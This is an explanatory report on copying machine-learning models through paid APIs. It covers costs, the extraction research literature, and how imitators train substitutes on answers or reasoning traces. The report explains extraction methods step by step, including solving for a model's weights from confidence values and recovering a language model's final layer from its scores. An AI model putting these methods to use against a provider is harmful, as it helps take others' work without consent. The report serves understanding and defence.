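# Copying a machine-learning model through its paid service: costs, prices, ownership and defences

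## What does it mean to copy a model through a paid service?

A machine-learning model is a computer program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Companies use such models to sort photographs, flag fraudulent payments and translate text. Large language models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, can also hold conversations and write software. Many companies that train models keep them on their own computers and charge customers for the answers. A rival can buy enough of those answers to train its own model to behave much like the original. Computer scientists described this problem in 2016, when the models were fairly simple. By 2026 it had become a dispute between American and Chinese AI companies, and between their governments.

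In this report, the *provider* is the company that trains a model and sells access to it, and the *imitator* is whoever trains their own model on the provider's answers. The two interact only through the *API* (application programming interface), which lets customers' programs send inputs to a model and get answers back, usually for a fee per use. A *query* is one input sent through the API, and it returns one answer.

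### How a model is trained

In its simplest form, training starts from a collection of inputs paired with the right answers, such as medical records with diagnoses or photographs with the names of the things they show. The model is a formula containing many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. A training program runs each example through the formula, compares the result with the right answer, and shifts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. After many rounds, the formula also gives sensible answers for inputs outside the collection. Mathematically, the model is a function *f* that turns an input *x* into an output *f*(*x*), and the training set is a list of pairs (*x*, *y*), where *y* is the answer that somebody judged to be correct. The developer ends up owning a file of numbers that stores the trained parameters.

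Large language models are trained in more stages. Developers first train the model to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, which requires no paid labelling because the text contains the right answer. They then train it on sample questions with good answers. In the last stage, called reinforcement learning, a program, a person or another model scores the model's attempts at tasks, and the training reinforces whatever scored well.

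### Where the money goes

Developers first spend money on data. They gather examples, clean them and, for much of the material, pay for annotation, which means attaching the correct answer to each example, traditionally by hand. This was once mostly simple labelling, but annotation for language models now requires specialists. According to The Information, a technology news outlet, firms that supply the AI laboratories hire experts in medicine, law and software engineering, and build mock versions of programs such as Excel and Salesforce for models to practise on.

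The next stage is design and experiments. A developer must choose the type and size of model, the mixture of data and many training settings, and most of what it tries never reaches a customer. For language models, this stage costs far more than the training run that produces the final model. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development computing in 2024, only 9.6% of it on the final runs of the models it released. The rest paid for trial runs at various scales, machine-generated training data, basic research and models that OpenAI kept to itself. The paper found a share of 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese developers, though the margins of error are wide and one video model accounts for a good part of MiniMax's figure.

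Even so, the final run alone is expensive. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts the cost of the most expensive run to date, which rose from under a million dollars a decade ago to hundreds of millions by July 2026.

Staff are the other large cost. *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?*, by the research group Epoch AI, attributes 47–67% of the cost of developing models of the GPT-4 generation to hardware, 29–49% to research staff and only 2–6% to energy. Company accounts also include the cost of serving customers. Epoch AI assembled the following figures for 2025, in millions of dollars.

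| | Anthropic (full year) | MiniMax (January–September) | Z.ai (January–June) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4,500 | 53 | 27 |
| Computing for research and training | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |
| Computing to answer customers' queries | 2,700 | 38 | 9 |
| Staff | 2,900 (includes all other costs) | 48 | 72 |
| Other | – | 86 | 48 |
| Total expenses | 9,700 | 314 | 312 |

The Anthropic column is the least reliable of the three because it comes from press reports of the company's own projections, whereas MiniMax and Z.ai published their own figures when they listed on the stock exchange. All three companies spent nearly as much on research and training as they earned from customers, or more. That balance can change quickly with growth. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that the company's listing prospectus shows $11.6 billion of revenue in the second quarter of 2026 and $5.6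 billion spent on computing, still its largest expense.

A provider pays most of these costs before the first sale, and they do not depend on the number of customers. It recovers the money a fraction of a cent or a few dollars at a time, by charging for queries or subscriptions. The business therefore depends on customers continuing to use the service and having no cheaper alternative.

### What a customer receives

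When a provider sells access to a model through an API, the file of parameters stays on the provider's computers. The customer's program sends an input, and the provider's computers run the model on it and send back only the result. Security researchers call this *black-box* access. The customer chooses the inputs and sees the outputs, but learns nothing directly about the model's formula or the examples it was trained on. Developers can instead let people download the model and run it themselves. The industry calls models released this way to everyone *open-weight* models.

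Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues surveyed the prediction services of the time in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016). A business could upload its data to these services, have a model trained on it and, in some cases, charge other people for the model's predictions. Amazon and Google offered only black-box access, and Google did not disclose which training method it used. Google charged at least $0.50 per 1,000 queries, while BigML, a smaller specialist firm, charged $0.10 to $5 depending on the customer's subscription.

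Tramèr and colleagues saw a tension in selling access to a model, because the owner wants to keep the model confidential but also wants the public to use it. The provider has to answer paying customers, and every answer reveals a little about the model. A single answer is of almost no use to a rival, but a customer can keep thousands of them.

A rival can use the model's answers as training data. Suppose a company sells a model that suggests diagnoses from patient records. A competitor with ten thousand unlabelled records would normally have to pay doctors to label them. Instead, it can send them to the API and get a diagnosis for each. At Google's minimum price in 2016, this would have cost $5. In the notation above, the competitor sends *x*, saves *f*(*x*), and ends up with pairs in the same form as an ordinary training set, but labelled by the provider's model. The same holds for language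 models, where the pairs are requests and written replies. Some of the answers will be wrong, and the competitor still has to find suitable inputs and pay for its own training.

How much an answer reveals about the model depends on what the provider includes in it. Nearly all the services in the 2016 survey returned a high-precision confidence value with each label, which is the probability the model assigned to its answer. These values help honest customers, who may want to send doubtful cases to a human, but they also let the researchers work out the parameters of some simple models exactly, much as one solves a set of equations. The obvious remedy is to leave out the confidence values, but honest customers would then lose them too.

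Providers of language models face a similar choice over the *reasoning trace*, the intermediate text that a model writes before its final answer. A trace shows users how the model reached its answer, but rivals can also use those steps to train their own models to reach similar answers. Providers often hide these traces or replace them with summaries. Google stopped displaying the traces of its Gemini models, probably for fear of copying, according to *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, an essay by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert in Interconnects. Open-weight reasoning models leave their traces visible.

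People may copy a model to use it without paying, but Tramèr and colleagues also worried that they would study the copy to learn about private records in the training data, or to find messages that get past a spam or fraud filter. These are privacy and security problems, and someone could cause them without wanting to sell anything. The commercial motive is the one that puts imitators in competition with providers.

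### Weight theft, distillation and imitation

Public argument about copied models tends to run together several activities that have little in common technically.

*Weight theft* means taking the file of parameters through a break-in, a dishonest employee or a leak. The thief then has the original model and can run or modify it without training anything. Providers guard against this with ordinary computer security, such as locked-down servers, limits on who can open the file and staff checks. These measures don't stop a customer from copying the model through its paid service, because that customer uses only the answers and never gets the file.

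*Distillation* means training one model, the "student", on the outputs of another, the "teacher". The word had a narrower meaning when Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean introduced the term "knowledge distillation" in 2015. Their student learned to match the teacher's whole probability distribution, meaning the probability it gave to every possible output. Lambert points out that an outsider cannot do this with today's commercial language models, because their APIs do not return the necessary information. People now use the word more loosely, for training a student on text that the teacher has written.

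Much distillation happens within a single company and is uncontroversial. A developer trains a large, costly model and then uses its outputs to train a smaller one that is cheaper to run. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes this as a common and legitimate way to make cheaper versions for customers. Lambert believes that one generation of Claude Sonnet, Anthropic's mid-sized model, owed much of its quality to distillation from the larger Claude Opus, and for a time Sonnet was the better of the two. A company may also distil someone else's model with permission, for instance under an open-weight licence that allows it.

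The remaining case is *imitation*, which means training a model on the answers of someone else's model without the owner's consent. The technique can be the same one the provider uses on its own models.

In the security literature, *model extraction* means recovering a model's behaviour or parameters through queries. It overlaps with imitation but is not the same thing. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, 2025) counts distillation through an API as extraction, along with the recovery of parameters, private training data and the hidden instructions that a business gives to a model. Recovering parameters through queries is hard to classify because the attacker obtains some of the original parameters without breaking into a system. So far this has worked completely only for small models and partially for large ones.

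Many researchers call all of this "model stealing". Tramèr and colleagues used the word in the title of their 2016 paper, but put "steal" in quotation marks when they explained what they meant by it. Later writers have been less careful. *Holistic risk assessment of inference attacks in machine learning* (2022) treats stealing and extraction as the same thing and asserts, without giving a legal argument, that it "essentially constitutes intellectual property theft". Providers prefer "distillation attack", and Anthropic calls the practice "illicit" when competitors do it. China's Ministry of Commerce objects to the word "attack" and describes distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, as Chen and Li (2026) reported in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* for the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. "Stealing" presupposes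 that the provider owns what the imitator takes, which is one party's position in the dispute. "Imitation" leaves that question open, so this report uses it from here on. Eric Wallace, Mitchell Stern and Dawn Song also chose it for a 2020 paper on translation systems, although they too spoke of imitation "attacks".

### From prediction services to language models

In 2016 Tramèr and colleagues copied models hosted by Amazon and BigML, and their copies agreed with the originals on every input tested. They had trained the originals in their own accounts, so nobody lost anything. In 2017 Nicolas Papernot and colleagues copied image classifiers and used the copies to craft pictures that would fool the originals. *Knockoff Nets* (2019) extended the work on image models, and by 2021 other researchers had copied models that turn one kind of picture into another; *Attackers Can Do Better* (2025)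 draws on both. In 2020 one group copied services built on BERT, an early language model from Google, and Wallace, Stern and Song copied commercial translation systems. In 2024 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered part of the parameters of language models in commercial use, the latest step in the line of research that *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) describes. Until then, the copying in the literature was done by researchers who wanted to demonstrate a weakness. It became a commercial dispute in 2025, when OpenAI accused the Chinese developer DeepSeek of training on reasoning traces taken from its models. In February 2026 Anthropic made similar accusations against DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, MiniMax and Moonshot. Several US government agencies issued an advisory on the practice that September, and at the end of the month OpenAI accused Moonshot as well (Ruberry,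 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

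## How is a copy made, and how close does it come?

Most copying follows four steps. The imitator picks a set of inputs, sends them through the API and saves the answers, trains a substitute model on these inputs and answers, and tests the substitute. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) still treats this as the standard procedure, ten years after the first demonstrations on commercial services. With the simplest models, the imitator can skip the training and calculate the parameters from a small number of answers.

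### Solving for the parameters

Logistic regression is a popular method for yes-or-no predictions. The model multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and converts the total into a probability *p* between 0 and 1. The conversion also works backwards:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *w*·*x* + *b*

*x* is the list of inputs, *w* the list of weights and *b* the constant, and *w*·*x* is the sum of each input multiplied by its weight. The API returns *p*, so the imitator can calculate the left-hand side. Each query therefore gives a linear equation in the unknown weights and constant. A model with *d* inputs has *d* + 1 unknowns, so *d* + 1 well-chosen queries are enough to find them.

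As an invented example, a model gives the probability that a bank should check a payment by hand. It has two inputs. The first is 1 if the payment goes abroad, and the second is 1 if the customer has paid the same person before. Someone can recover the model with three queries.

| Query | Answer *p* | ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0 | *b* = 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0.731 | 1 | first weight = 1 |
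| (0, 1) | 0.119 | −2 | second weight = −2 |

The imitator can now answer any query without the bank. For a payment abroad to a familiar person, (1, 1), the total is 1 − 2 = −1, which converts to a probability of 0.269, the same figure the bank's own API would return. The same three queries would be enough to copy the model whether the bank had trained it on a hundred payments or a million.

When Tramèr and colleagues tried this on a range of public datasets, models of this kind needed 41 queries on average and never more than 113, which would have cost less than ten cents at Google's prices. Models with more than two classes have no such simple solution, but a computer can search for the parameters that best reproduce the collected answers. On Amazon's service, it took 650 queries and 70 seconds to copy a model that reads handwritten digits. A small neural network with 2,225 parameters took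 11,125 queries, and the copy agreed with it on more than 99.9% of test inputs.

Decision trees, which sort each input through a series of questions, needed a different method. Every input that ends up in the same branch gets the same confidence value, so that value can identify the branch. The researchers changed one feature of an input at a time and noted where the confidence value changed, which showed them where the tree splits. This took 1,150 queries for one tree on BigML and 4,013 for another. When they copied several types of model with the confidence values switched off, the copies still matched the originals on more than 99% of possible inputs, but needed up to 100 times as many queries.

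Exact recovery becomes much harder as neural networks grow. In *High-Fidelity Extraction of Neural Network Models*, Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) recovered networks with a single hidden layer, meaning one layer of units between the input and the output. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and passes on the total if it is positive, or zero if it is not. As the input moves along a straight line, the output therefore changes at a constant rate until a unit switches on or off, where the slope changes. From the difference between the two slopes, the researchers could work out the weights going into that unit, except for their sign, which took a further step. Once they had found every point where the slope changed, they used ordinary algebra to work out the last layer.

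The method needs the network's raw scores to about sixteen significant digits, far more than a customer needs. It can also fail badly. Jagielski and colleagues proved that some networks behave unusually only on a tiny fraction of inputs, and that the number of queries needed to find those inputs can grow exponentially with the network's size. *In Model Extraction, Don't Just Ask 'How?': Ask 'Why?'* (Jagielski and Papernot, 2020) reports that follow-up work extended the method to somewhat deeper networks.

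In 2024 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered only the last layer of large language models, which have billions of parameters in dozens of layers. At the end of each step, a language model has a list of perhaps one or two thousand internal numbers. It multiplies this list by a large matrix to get a score for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary, which may have 50,000 entries or more. Because the scores all come from the same short list, they can vary in only one or two thousand independent ways. Someone who collects the scores for enough different prompts can count those ways, which gives the length of the list, known as the model's width. The same calculation gives the matrix, except for an unknown mixing of its columns.

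For under $20 in queries, Carlini and colleagues recovered the final matrix of ada and babbage, two older OpenAI models, and found that their widths were 1,024 and 2,048. They also found the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which ChatGPT used at the time, and estimated that recovering its final matrix would cost less than $2,000. They could not recover the earlier layers, which do most of the computation, and the final matrix cannot answer questions without them. Their method relied on API features that OpenAI and Google changed after learning of the attack.

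### Training a substitute

For larger models the imitator trains a substitute on the provider's answers. The error that training reduces is called the *loss*. If the API returns a probability for every class, the usual loss for one query is

*L* = −Σ *p*ₖ ln *q*ₖ

where *p*ₖ is the provider's probability for class *k*, *q*ₖ is the substitute's, and Σ means adding up over all the classes. The loss is smallest when the two sets of probabilities are identical. If the API returns only the top label, the imitator treats that label as certain and everything else as impossible. All but one of the terms disappear, which leaves *L* = −ln *q*, with *q* the substitute's probability for the label that the provider returned.

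Suppose the provider's model gives a photograph probabilities of 0.7 for wolf, 0.2 for dog and 0.1 for fox, while the half-trained substitute gives 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the imitator sees all three of the provider's probabilities, the substitute's loss is 0.89, and training can reduce it to 0.80 by matching them. If the imitator sees only the top label, the loss is 0.69 and training keeps reducing it until the substitute is completely certain of wolf, because the label doesn't show that the provider's model also gave some probability to dog and fox.

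Correia-Silva, Berriel and colleagues (2018) found in *Copycat CNN* that an image model can be copied using almost any large collection of photographs, even one unlike the provider's own training data. They sent about 3.4 million ordinary pictures from public collections to three models they had trained themselves, and kept only the top label for each picture. The models recognised facial expressions, everyday objects and pedestrian crossings in satellite images, and the copies reached 93.7%, 98.6% and 99.2% of the originals' accuracy, respectively. A model for facial expressions can only answer with an expression, so it will label even a photograph of a teapot "happy" or "sad", and that label still carries some information about where the model draws its boundaries. In these tests the original and the copy shared a network design and started from the same publicly available parameters, which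 probably helped.

The same team also copied a commercial service, Microsoft's Azure Emotion API. The queries for the 3.4 million pictures cost $342.07 and took almost four days, while those for a smaller set of 65,660 pictures of faces cost $6.57. The two copies scored 34.1% and 35.4% on a test set, against 35.1% for the API. These similar scores are only limited evidence that the copies behave like the API, because Microsoft's model did badly on the test and two models can easily get the same low score by making different mistakes.

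*Knockoff Nets* (Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, 2018) used far fewer queries but assumed that the API returned full probabilities. The researchers sent 60,000 random photographs to each of four image models and trained copies on the answers. The copies reached as much as 96% of the original's accuracy on everyday objects, 89% on 200 species of bird and 82% on grades of diabetic eye disease, although more than nine in ten of the bird species appeared nowhere in the photographs. A program that learned which pictures were worth sending cut the queries for the bird model from 60,000 to 10,000 when the pool it chose from included the provider's own training pictures, but it helped much less with unrelated pictures. For $30 in queries to a commercial service that describes faces, the researchers also trained copies that achieved 76–82% of the service's score on test pictures labelled with its help.

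*Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019) pointed out that these results depend on the API returning the full list of probabilities and on the imitator starting from a capable network that someone else has already trained and published. The first condition matters a good deal for image models with many classes. In Orekondy and colleagues' tests on 256 kinds of object, copies trained on top labels alone reached 76–84% of the original's accuracy, compared with 96% when the API returned its five highest probabilities. Rounding the probabilities to two decimal places barely reduced the copies' accuracy.

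The second condition became more important when the method moved to text. In 2018 Google released BERT for anyone to download. Companies could add a small layer for a particular task, such as judging whether a review was favourable, and train the model a little further on their own labelled examples. In *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019) built several models this way to stand in for commercial ones, then copied them, starting the copies from BERT as well.

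The queries were either real text from Wikipedia or random words in random order. One nonsense query began "cent 1977, preparation (120 remote Program finance", and the review model gave it a 77% chance of being negative. The costs below are estimates at Google's prices, and the scores are for real test questions that were not used to train the copy.

| Task | Queries | Query bill | Original's score | Copy, nonsense queries | Copy, Wikipedia queries |
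|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this sentence from a film review positive? | 67,349 | $62 | 93.1 | 90.1 | 91.4 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 392,702 | $388 | 85.8 | 76.3 | 77.8 |
| Find the answer to a question in a passage | 87,599 | $115 | 90.6 | 79.1 | 86.1 |
| Answer yes or no about a passage | 9,427 | $5 | 76.1 | training failed | 66.8 |
| The same, with 50 times the queries | 471,350 | $516 | 76.1 | – | 72.7 |

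The copies did well where the task was easy. On the yes-or-no questions, a program that always gave the more common answer would have scored 62.1, so the $5 copy had learned very little. Getting most of the way to the original cost about a hundred times as much. Extra queries soon brought diminishing returns on other tasks too. With a tenth of the queries, the Wikipedia copy of the review model already scored 89.6. Copies trained on only the top labels, without the probabilities, lost less than one point, perhaps because probabilities add little detail when there are only two or three possible answers.

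Nonsense queries work because the copy starts from BERT, which already contains a great deal of general information about language. The imitator needs to copy only the small adjustment that the provider made for the task. Krishna and colleagues confirmed that copying was harder when the imitator did not start from a pretrained model.

In 2020 Eric Wallace, Mitchell Stern and Dawn Song copied three commercial machine translation systems, which return whole sentences instead of labels. They sent the systems sentences to translate, then trained their own systems on the sentences and their translations. The copies scored within 0.6 points of the originals on BLEU, a 100-point scale that measures how much a translation overlaps with a human one. This was true both for a pair of languages with plenty of available text and for a pair with little.

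### Accuracy, fidelity and exact equivalence

All these scores measure how often the copy is right, which is different from how often it agrees with the original. Jagielski and colleagues separate the two. If *f* is the original, *g* the copy and *y* the correct answer to an input *x*, then

- accuracy is the probability that *g*(*x*) = *y*;
- fidelity is the probability that *g*(*x*) = *f*(*x*);
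- the two models are functionally equivalent if *g*(*x*) = *f*(*x*) for every possible input.

Suppose the original labels 90 of 100 test pictures correctly. A copy that repeats all its answers has a fidelity of 100% and an accuracy of 90%, while a copy that gets every picture right has a fidelity of 90% and an accuracy of 100%. Someone who wants to sell a cheaper service would rather have the more accurate copy. Someone studying the copy to get messages past a spam filter needs the one with higher fidelity, because they are looking for the original's mistakes.

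Jagielski and colleagues tested how accurate a copy could be in a demanding case. The original was an image model trained on a billion Instagram pictures, and the imitator had ImageNet, a public collection of 1.3 million photographs. They scored each model by how often the right category was among its top five guesses. The original scored 97.2%. A copy trained on the original's answers to all 1.3 million photographs scored 94.3%, but the same network trained on ImageNet's own free labels scored 93.7%. Querying the original therefore improved accuracy by about half a percentage point. With a tenth of the photographs, the gain was a little over one point.

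The provider's labels help much more when an imitator has pictures but no labels. In a second experiment, the team gave the imitator the original's training pictures without labels and used a method that learns from both labelled and unlabelled pictures. After 250 queries, a copy of a model that reads house numbers was right 95.8% of the time, against 97.4% for the original, which had learned from 73,257 labelled pictures. On a harder set of pictures of everyday objects, the copy was right 88.0% of the time after 250 queries and 93.3% after 4,000, against 95.8% for the original.

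However many queries an imitator makes, there is a limit to how closely the copy can match the original. Training starts from random parameters and takes the examples in random order, so even an imitator with the provider's exact data and training program would get a different model. Jagielski and colleagues trained the same small network repeatedly on the same pictures of clothing, and two versions agreed on as few as 92% of test pictures. When they fixed every random choice they could control, agreement peaked at about 95%, because graphics chips introduce small variations.

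Agreement also falls quickly on unusual inputs. Krishna and colleagues found that their copy of the passage-reading model agreed with the original at 86.6 on a 100-point overlap scale for real questions, but at 59.2 for new Wikipedia queries of the kind they had trained it on. Five models that differed only in their random starting points agreed with one another at 53.0 on these queries, so the original's answers to them were partly arbitrary.

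### Which choices matter most?

By 2025, dozens of papers had been published on copying image models, and they often contradicted each other about how to do it. For *Attackers Can Do Better*, Daryna Oliynyk, Rudolf Mayer and Andreas Rauber trained three original models on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, and copied each in 180 different ways. They assumed that the API returned only the top label for each picture.

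The copy's accuracy depended heavily on the pictures the imitator used. With 10,000 queries, a copy trained on the provider's own pictures was right 92.0% of the time, compared with 93.6% for the original. A copy trained on similar pictures from a different collection was right 84.8% of the time, and one trained on pictures from an image generator 73.7%. An imitator with only generated pictures would also overestimate the copy's accuracy, because copies trained on them scored about 95% on other generated pictures but at most 77% on real ones. An imitator whose pictures were harder than the provider's underestimated the copy's accuracy.

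A pretrained starting point seems to matter just as much. With 1,000 of the provider's own pictures, a small network trained from scratch reached 50%, while two larger networks pretrained on a large public collection reached 79% and 82%. The networks differed in size as well as pretraining, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed. The study found little reason to guess the provider's network design, a concern in earlier papers. The imitator should instead match the network to the amount of data it has, using a smaller one for a few thousand pictures and a larger one for tens of thousands.

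Choosing queries cleverly helped less than much of the earlier literature suggests. Picking the pictures on which the copy was least certain added up to five points at 10,000 queries, but was unreliable below that because a half-trained copy's uncertainty was a poor guide to which pictures would improve it. Selection did make generated pictures more practical, bringing the copy to 78.5% with 10,000 queries, whereas earlier attempts without real pictures had typically used millions. But some of those earlier copies were better, and the best one made from labels alone reached 87.9% after 8 million queries.

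Better originals were also easier to copy faithfully. The most accurate of the three, at 97.1%, had the closest copy, which agreed with it on 96.8% of test pictures. This is because copies learn correct answers far more readily than errors. One copy reproduced 98% of its original's correct answers and only 21% of its errors. It was also more accurate than its original, at 96.7% compared with 93.6%, because it was pretrained and did not learn most of the original's errors.

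These figures come from tests on tiny images sorted into ten classes, so the exact numbers will not carry over to a large commercial model. The advantage of a strong starting model probably will carry over, since it also appears in the work on BERT and in the disagreement over language models.

### Copying what a language model can do

A chatbot's reply is a long series of choices, one word or word fragment at a time, and the API normally returns only the words it chose. An imitator therefore trains with the top-label loss from above and applies it to every word in turn:

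*L* = −Σ ln *q*(next word | prompt and reply so far)

The sum runs over all the words in the saved reply. Training adjusts the imitator's model to assign a high probability to each word of the provider's reply, given everything before it.

This approach looked very successful in early 2023, when several groups trained freely available models on ChatGPT's replies and reported results close to the original. Later that year, Arnav Gudibande and colleagues tested it in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, training models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens (words and word fragments) of imitation data. Human raters judged the imitators competitive with ChatGPT, but on tests of factual knowledge, programming and other skills, they had closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT, except on tasks that the training data covered heavily. They had learned to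 write confident, well-organised answers in ChatGPT's style, which raters who didn't check the facts could easily mistake for ability. The paper concluded that imitators would need either far more data or a better starting model to close the gap.

Both of those conditions have since changed, and imitators can now also train on reasoning traces instead of replies alone. The clearest early evidence that traces help came in January 2025 from DeepSeek, which trained smaller models on 800,000 examples written by its own reasoning model, R1. One of them, built on a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, solved about 73% of the problems on a difficult American mathematics competition. When DeepSeek trained the same Alibaba model by reinforcement learning, without R1's traces, the model solved 47%. DeepSeek was distilling its own model and had every trace, so the result shows what the technique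 can do under good conditions.

Outsiders can benefit too. In *s1: Simple test-time scaling* (2025), Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues collected reasoning traces from one of Google's Gemini models for 1,000 carefully chosen questions, then trained another 32-billion-parameter Alibaba model on them. The share of problems it solved in the same competition rose from about a quarter to half. A thousand examples can't contain much mathematics, so the Alibaba model must already have known most of what it needed, and the traces taught it to apply that knowledge in longer reasoning.

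*The Distillation Game* (2026) directly compares training on traces with training on answers alone. It trains Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model from Meta, on output from three commercial models and tests it on two sets of mathematics problems.

| Training material | School word problems (GSM8K) | Competition problems (MATH) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Questions and answers only | 3.4% | 11.3% |
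| Traces from Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 51.8% | 12.1% |
| Traces from Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.6% | 16.3% |
| Traces from GPT-5.4 mini | 54.8% | 14.8% |

The traces made a large difference on the school problems and a modest one on the harder set. The first column probably exaggerates their value. Meta's own instruction-trained version of this small model solves most of the school problems, so a starting score below 1% suggests that the untrained model mainly failed to set out its working in a usable form. Traces would teach it to do that quickly, but so would other material. The harder problems are a better measure of new ability, and on those the student scored five points higher with the best traces than with plain answers. In the same experiments, summaries of the traces helped the student less than full traces did, but they still helped, which matters because providers often show only summaries.

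A stronger teacher does not always produce a better student. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) cites several studies in which small models learned poorly from the traces of much more capable ones, even when every trace ended in the right answer. The paper predicts which traces will help by giving the student part of a solution and measuring how often the student finishes it correctly. If the solution skips steps that a large model doesn't need, a small model gains little from reading the beginning. An imitator can therefore waste money by buying answers from the most expensive model available if its own model is too weak to follow them.

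The imitator can also use the provider's model to score its own model's answers during reinforcement learning, usually against a list of criteria. If the imitator's model makes four attempts at a task and they score 2, 5, 9 and 4, the average is 5, so training makes answers like the third more likely, makes answers like the first and fourth less likely, and leaves the second alone. In its 2026 complaint against DeepSeek, Anthropic accused the company of using Claude in this way.

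Marking has some advantages for an imitator. The student practises in its own words instead of memorising someone else's, and a score is only a few characters long, whereas a trace can run to thousands of words. But the provider's model has to read every attempt, and training needs a great many of them. The student may also learn to write whatever scores well, including answers that look good but are wrong. And marking can only strengthen answers that the student already produces some of the time. If all its attempts at a problem fail, the scores teach it little, while a trace would show it one way to the solution.

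## What does the imitator save, and what must it still pay for?

When Anthropic complained about distillation in February 2026, it argued that competitors could acquire a model's capabilities at a fraction of the cost of developing them. Many of the experiments on image and text services seem to support this, with bills of a few dollars. Those bills usually cover only the query fees, so a fair test has to add up the other costs too. Imitation pays when

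query fees + unlabelled data + training + risk of losing access < data + annotation + design + training

The left side is what the imitator spends. The right side is what it would spend on developing an equally good model independently.

In the medical example from the first section, a competitor could have ten thousand patient records labelled for $5 at Google's 2016 price. Suppose a doctor would charge $2 to label each record and a hospital charges $10 to supply one. An independent developer would pay $120,000 for labelled records, and the imitator would pay $100,005. The imitator saves only about a sixth of the total, because it must still buy the records.

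### What a few dollars buys

In *CloudLeak*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2020) copied image models on several commercial platforms at some of the lowest costs published. They began with a few pictures of roughly the right kind and altered each one slightly so that it fell close to the boundary between two of the copy's categories. They sent these pictures to the service, retrained the copy on the answers and repeated the process. The table compares the results with copies trained on the same number of unaltered pictures.

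| Service and task | Queries | Fees | Original's accuracy | Copy, altered pictures | Copy, unaltered pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, traffic signs | 2,150 | $2.15 | 77.9% | 76.1% | 70.0% |
| Microsoft, flowers | 2,550 | $7.65 | 90.7% | 88.1% | 79.2% |
| Clarifai, offensive pictures | 1,500 | $1.80 | 92.1% | 91.6% | 76.1% |
| Face++, emotions in faces | 2,000 | $1.00 | 72.1% | 70.8% | 58.1% |

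The fees were below $3 for three of the four models, but they don't cover the networks that the copies started from, which other people had trained on large public collections and given away. For the emotion service, Yu and colleagues used a network already trained to recognise 2,622 people and a collection of 4,900 posed photographs of facial expressions. They had also trained the two Microsoft models they copied, using public, labelled collections. A rival who wanted a traffic-sign model could have downloaded the same 39,000 labelled pictures and would not have needed Microsoft's answers.

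Training adds little to the cost of narrow tasks like these. *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?*, a 2026 guide for political scientists, estimates that adapting a freely available language model to sort texts about political violence costs $5 to $15 in computing. It also found that the adapted model did better than every commercial API in the comparison.

Design costs money too, and Wang and Gong (2018), in *Stealing Hyperparameters in Machine Learning*, showed how a customer can avoid some of that expense. Many simple models learn by minimising a sum of two parts, the error on the training data and a penalty on large weights:

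error + λ × penalty

The penalty stops the model from fitting random quirks in the data. The number λ sets the penalty's strength and is a *hyperparameter*, a setting chosen before training. Finding a good value means training the model many times with different values. Amazon's service charged for computing, so this search made up most of the customer's bill.

A customer can work out λ from the final weights, because training stops where a small change in any weight no longer reduces the sum. For example, if a model has a single weight *w* that minimises (10 − *w*)² + λ*w*², then λ = (10 − *w*)/*w*, so a customer who sees that *w* is 8 can calculate that λ is 0.25.

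Wang and Gong searched for the hyperparameter λ on only 3% of a set of bank records. They then used 200 queries to recover the resulting model's weights with Tramèr and colleagues' equation-solving method, calculated λ from the weights, and trained on the whole set with that value. This cost $0.16, compared with $1.02 for a full search, and the model's accuracy differed from the full search's by 0.92% in relative terms. Training only on a 15% sample cost $0.15, but the relative difference was 5.1%.

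The method cut the bill by 84%, and in simulations the saving grew with the amount of data. But this customer already had all the data and labels, and saved only on tuning. For large language models, the closest equivalent is recovering the model's width, which is one of a great many design decisions.

Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Mind Your Weight(s)*, made a much larger estimate of the development costs that a copier can avoid, at $772,040 for a face-recognition model. It has three parts:

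- $9,000 to label 750,000 pictures, at 1.2 cents each;
- $38,040 to store the pictures and rent one training machine, running day and night for a year;
- $725,000 to employ five engineers for a year, at $145,000 each.

Staff account for 94% of the total and annotation for about 1%. That split depends on the low price for labels. Sun and colleagues give prices of up to 84 cents for more difficult labels, and at 84 cents the same pictures would cost $630,000 to annotate, nearly as much as the engineers.

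The estimate also concerns weight theft, because Sun and colleagues were studying model files that people could extract from phone apps. Someone who has the file doesn't need to train a model, but an imitator would still have to employ engineers to collect pictures, write the querying program, and train and test the copy. If two engineers could do this in six months, they would cost $145,000, while 750,000 queries would cost between $750 and $7,500 at the prices of the time. The saving would be large, but nearly all of it would come from needing fewer engineers for less time, and none of these experiments measured that reduction.

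A company that only wants to use such a model can also buy a licence. Face++ charged $50,000 to $200,000 a year for unlimited use on customers' own devices, so for many companies copying could save at most that fee.

### When the provider only supplies labels

*Beyond Labeling Oracles* (Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) makes the most detailed case against the idea that copying is cheap. It argues that to copy a model successfully, an imitator usually needs to have data like the provider's already, and that the provider's model then does little more than label it. The imitator might get those labels elsewhere for a similar price.

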